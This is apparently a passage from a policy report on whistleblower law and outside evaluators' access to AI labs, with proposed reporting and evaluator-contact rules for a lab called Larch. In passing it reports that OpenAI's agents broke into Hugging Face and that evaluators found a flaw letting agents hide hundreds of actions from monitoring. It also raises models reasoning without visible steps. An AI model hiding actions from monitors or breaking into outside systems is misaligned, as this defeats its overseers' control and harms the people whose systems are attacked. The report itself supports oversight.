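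According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report a breach of its requirements, but it protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI considers the scope of "covered employee" unclear. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify, because assessing that risk isn't her job. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts were broader and mentioned contractors. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also think the wording is inadequate, but argue that the state could improve the situation by how it interprets the law.

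The law may protect reports about poor security more broadly than it first appears to. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. An employee at one of these labs who reports that it ignores its published security practices is therefore reporting a breach of the law, and a security team that treated her as a troublemaker would be punishing her for trying to improve security.

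In May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. The bill still needs to pass Congress, and in January 2026 CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal AI proposals in general as stalled.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report to an authority without first telling their employer. They can go public if nobody acts on the report in time, usually within three months, or if they have reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. A researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't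 use the directive against an American employer.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers above them, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | Public authorities, managers above them, colleagues who can investigate |
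| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers to the public, security weaknesses | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's channel, national and EU authorities, sometimes the public |

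None of the American recipients is an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the Attorney General that a model may escape its developer's control, but if she tells METR the same thing, she depends on her employer's rules. An insider risk team could easily miss this difference, because both conversations look like contact with an outsider. California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, according to ITPro. A lab might therefore see a report to that office as help for an opponent in court, but the report would still be protected.

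Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A lab that recorded its reason as "loss of trust" would struggle to prove this. A court deciding whether to suspend the dismissal must also consider the effect on other covered employees who might want to speak up.

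### What the labs have promised

OpenAI said in 2024 that its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency. That promise doesn't settle what they may tell an evaluator. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety commitment, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Both companies must now also meet SB 53's requirements, which a later management can't withdraw.

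On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar led 19 other House Democrats in a letter asking OpenAI's Sam Altman for a stronger promise, that the company would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter repeated a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

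Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. It isn't publicly known whether the company did. OpenAI had answered an earlier set of questions from Representative Casar on 31 August. According to his office, the company referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research. The lawmakers complained that the answer left out the two employees' warnings.

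### A reporting channel that security cannot read

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously and to give whoever made the report a monthly update on what has happened. Larch won't know whom to update when a report is anonymous, but it can meet both requirements by using an outside provider that gives each report a case number and a password. The employee can then log in to read replies and answer questions without revealing her name.

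Larch should open this channel to all staff, since an employee may not know whether a court would consider her "covered". Staff should also be able to use it from their own phones. A security team that manages every company laptop can see which websites staff visit, so Larch should keep visits to the reporting page out of its logs. Larch's AI search tools shouldn't index the reports.

The details in an anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it. If only three people ran the test it describes, the head of that team will quickly guess which of them it was. The person who receives reports should reword the concern before passing it on and leave out details that the next reader doesn't need. If the lab can't investigate without revealing the source, the employee should be able to choose whether the investigation goes ahead, unless there is an immediate danger to life.

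Some reports will also contain evidence of a security breach. If an employee writes that someone is copying weights, the recipient has to tell the security team about the copying, but not who reported it.

### A check for retaliation

Before Larch dismisses, suspends or demotes anyone, a reviewer outside both security and the person's management chain should check whether she has raised a concern recently, perhaps in the past two years. If she has, the reviewer should ask whether Larch would do the same to a colleague who had kept quiet. Suppose Larch wants to dismiss her for using an unapproved messaging app, but gave warnings to the last five people it caught doing so. It should give her a warning too, unless her messages contained something much worse.

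The check could expose people who have complained. If only whistleblowers' cases went to the reviewer, investigators could tell from a delay that the employee had reported something. Larch should therefore send every serious case through the check and allow two working days for each, whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer can't match anonymous reports to a name, so the employee under investigation should be able to tell the reviewer in confidence that she wrote one, and prove it with the report's case number.

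A thief could abuse this check by filing a safety concern the day before he expects to be caught. He would gain little, since Larch can cut off his access and preserve the evidence while the reviewer works. If Larch can show that he copied the files and that it would dismiss anyone who did so, the dismissal goes ahead. SB 53 likewise allows a company to dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to a retaliation claim.

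### A route to the board

Employees need a way to report concerns that are about an executive or that executives have already dismissed. SB 53 requires a large developer to share anonymous reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses from receiving it. For Larch, quarterly sharing would be too slow when a release is a week away, and it would give a copy to every officer who isn't accused. One named director who isn't an executive could receive urgent reports directly.

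Reaching the board is not enough. Aschenbrenner says his memo to directors was one reason he lost his job, and the three safety researchers say they had discussed their outside contacts with board members. Larch could require the director to reply in writing within 30 days, or within two days if a release is imminent. It could also give him a budget to hire an outside expert, so that he wouldn't have to rely on the executives for technical advice about a complaint against them. The lab should also treat a report to the board as an authorised disclosure, even if it contains information that the director wouldn't normally see.

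### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can inform the public about risks that a lab can't describe in full, but they learn a good deal about the lab's secrets by doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that publishing everything relevant to safety could help malicious actors or reveal commercial information, so evaluators should see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

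CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic redacted and whether it agrees. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Hindustan Times adds that staff should not share certain categories of information that Anthropic thinks are especially likely to leak, including "model architectures".

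That exclusion protects some of a lab's most valuable insights, but it may also cover a serious safety question. The OpenAI researchers worried about architectures that would let models reason without writing down their steps. An evaluator who can't learn about a new architecture may not know that a lab is building such a model until it exists.

METR published its first results under Anthropic's redaction terms within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information. That seems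 broader than the few categories in the October announcement, though the assessment and the announcement may have had different terms.

Readers of the assessment therefore have to take much of it on trust. But METR was free to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are missing.

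### OpenAI's pilot and later agreements

OpenAI gave evaluators less freedom in its pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

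OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. According to Hindustan Times, METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some findings, so OpenAI presumably agreed to that statement. Both evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

The limits matter because OpenAI has relied on evaluators' work when answering politicians. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack and given them data from only one week of it. If a company chooses what evaluators see, it can't fairly present their findings as a check on what they weren't shown.

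According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in widening evaluators' access. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR and three other evaluators are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement. thezvi points out that the agreements are short pilots, give no access to Slack and limit whom the evaluators may talk to. Apollo Research, which tests whether models act covertly against their developers, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

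One of Apollo's terms could discourage OpenAI employees from speaking to it. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI may learn what an employee said, and if only two people knew it, OpenAI may be able to narrow the source to those two. Apollo could reduce this risk by submitting many statements together, without names, and including some that it has already confirmed elsewhere.

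Labs do have reason to be cautious, because evaluators might take secrets to a rival and their systems can attract thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only some of its staff may see. A lab and METR could agree which level matches each of the lab's own labels, so that researchers know how METR will treat a document before they share it.

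### Rules for contact with evaluators

Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Larch could adopt the following.

> You may talk to the evaluators named on our internal list about your work, without asking permission each time and without your manager present. Use the shared evaluator channel or our video calls, or meet in the evaluators' office, where we don't record conversations. Don't use personal messaging apps for this work. If an evaluator contacts you on one, move the conversation to the shared channel. Don't share customer data, legal advice, details of open investigations or the technical details of unreleased architectures. If one of these topics affects safety, you may still tell the evaluator so and describe the effect. If you are unsure, ask either of our two contact officers, one from research and one from security. You will get a written answer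 within one working day, and you can rely on it even if we later decide it was wrong. If you share something by mistake, tell either officer within a day of noticing. We won't discipline you for a mistake made in good faith. Changes to these rules apply only from the day we announce them. Nothing here limits your right to speak to a lawyer, regulator or prosecutor.

The exception for safety effects would let a researcher tell METR that a planned model writes down far less of its reasoning than the last one, without explaining how the design achieves this. If METR needed the design to judge the risk, the contact officers could let a METR employee read the document on Larch's premises. Refusals should go to the director who receives safety reports, because a lab has an incentive to classify embarrassing information as architecture.

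The two officers will sometimes disagree. The officer from research should decide whether the information matters for safety, and the officer from security should decide whether the evaluator can protect it. If both answers are yes, the researcher can share it. If the officers can't agree within the day, the charter's approver should decide the next day, and the researcher should wait until then.

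"Good faith" also needs a definition, or Larch could say that anyone it wanted to dismiss had not acted in good faith. A mistake could count as good faith if the researcher believed the rules allowed what she did, gained nothing improper from it and reported it once she realised. Someone who sends the same excluded document again after a written refusal would not qualify. A first mistake might still lead to training or a temporary loss of access to the file, provided the lab treats everyone the same way.

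Rules like these would have decided part of the OpenAI dispute against the researchers, because Korbak's use of Signal would have been a clear breach. With a written ruling, Balesni could have shown exactly what OpenAI had allowed him to discuss with Greenblatt, and the company could have pointed to any sentence that went beyond it.
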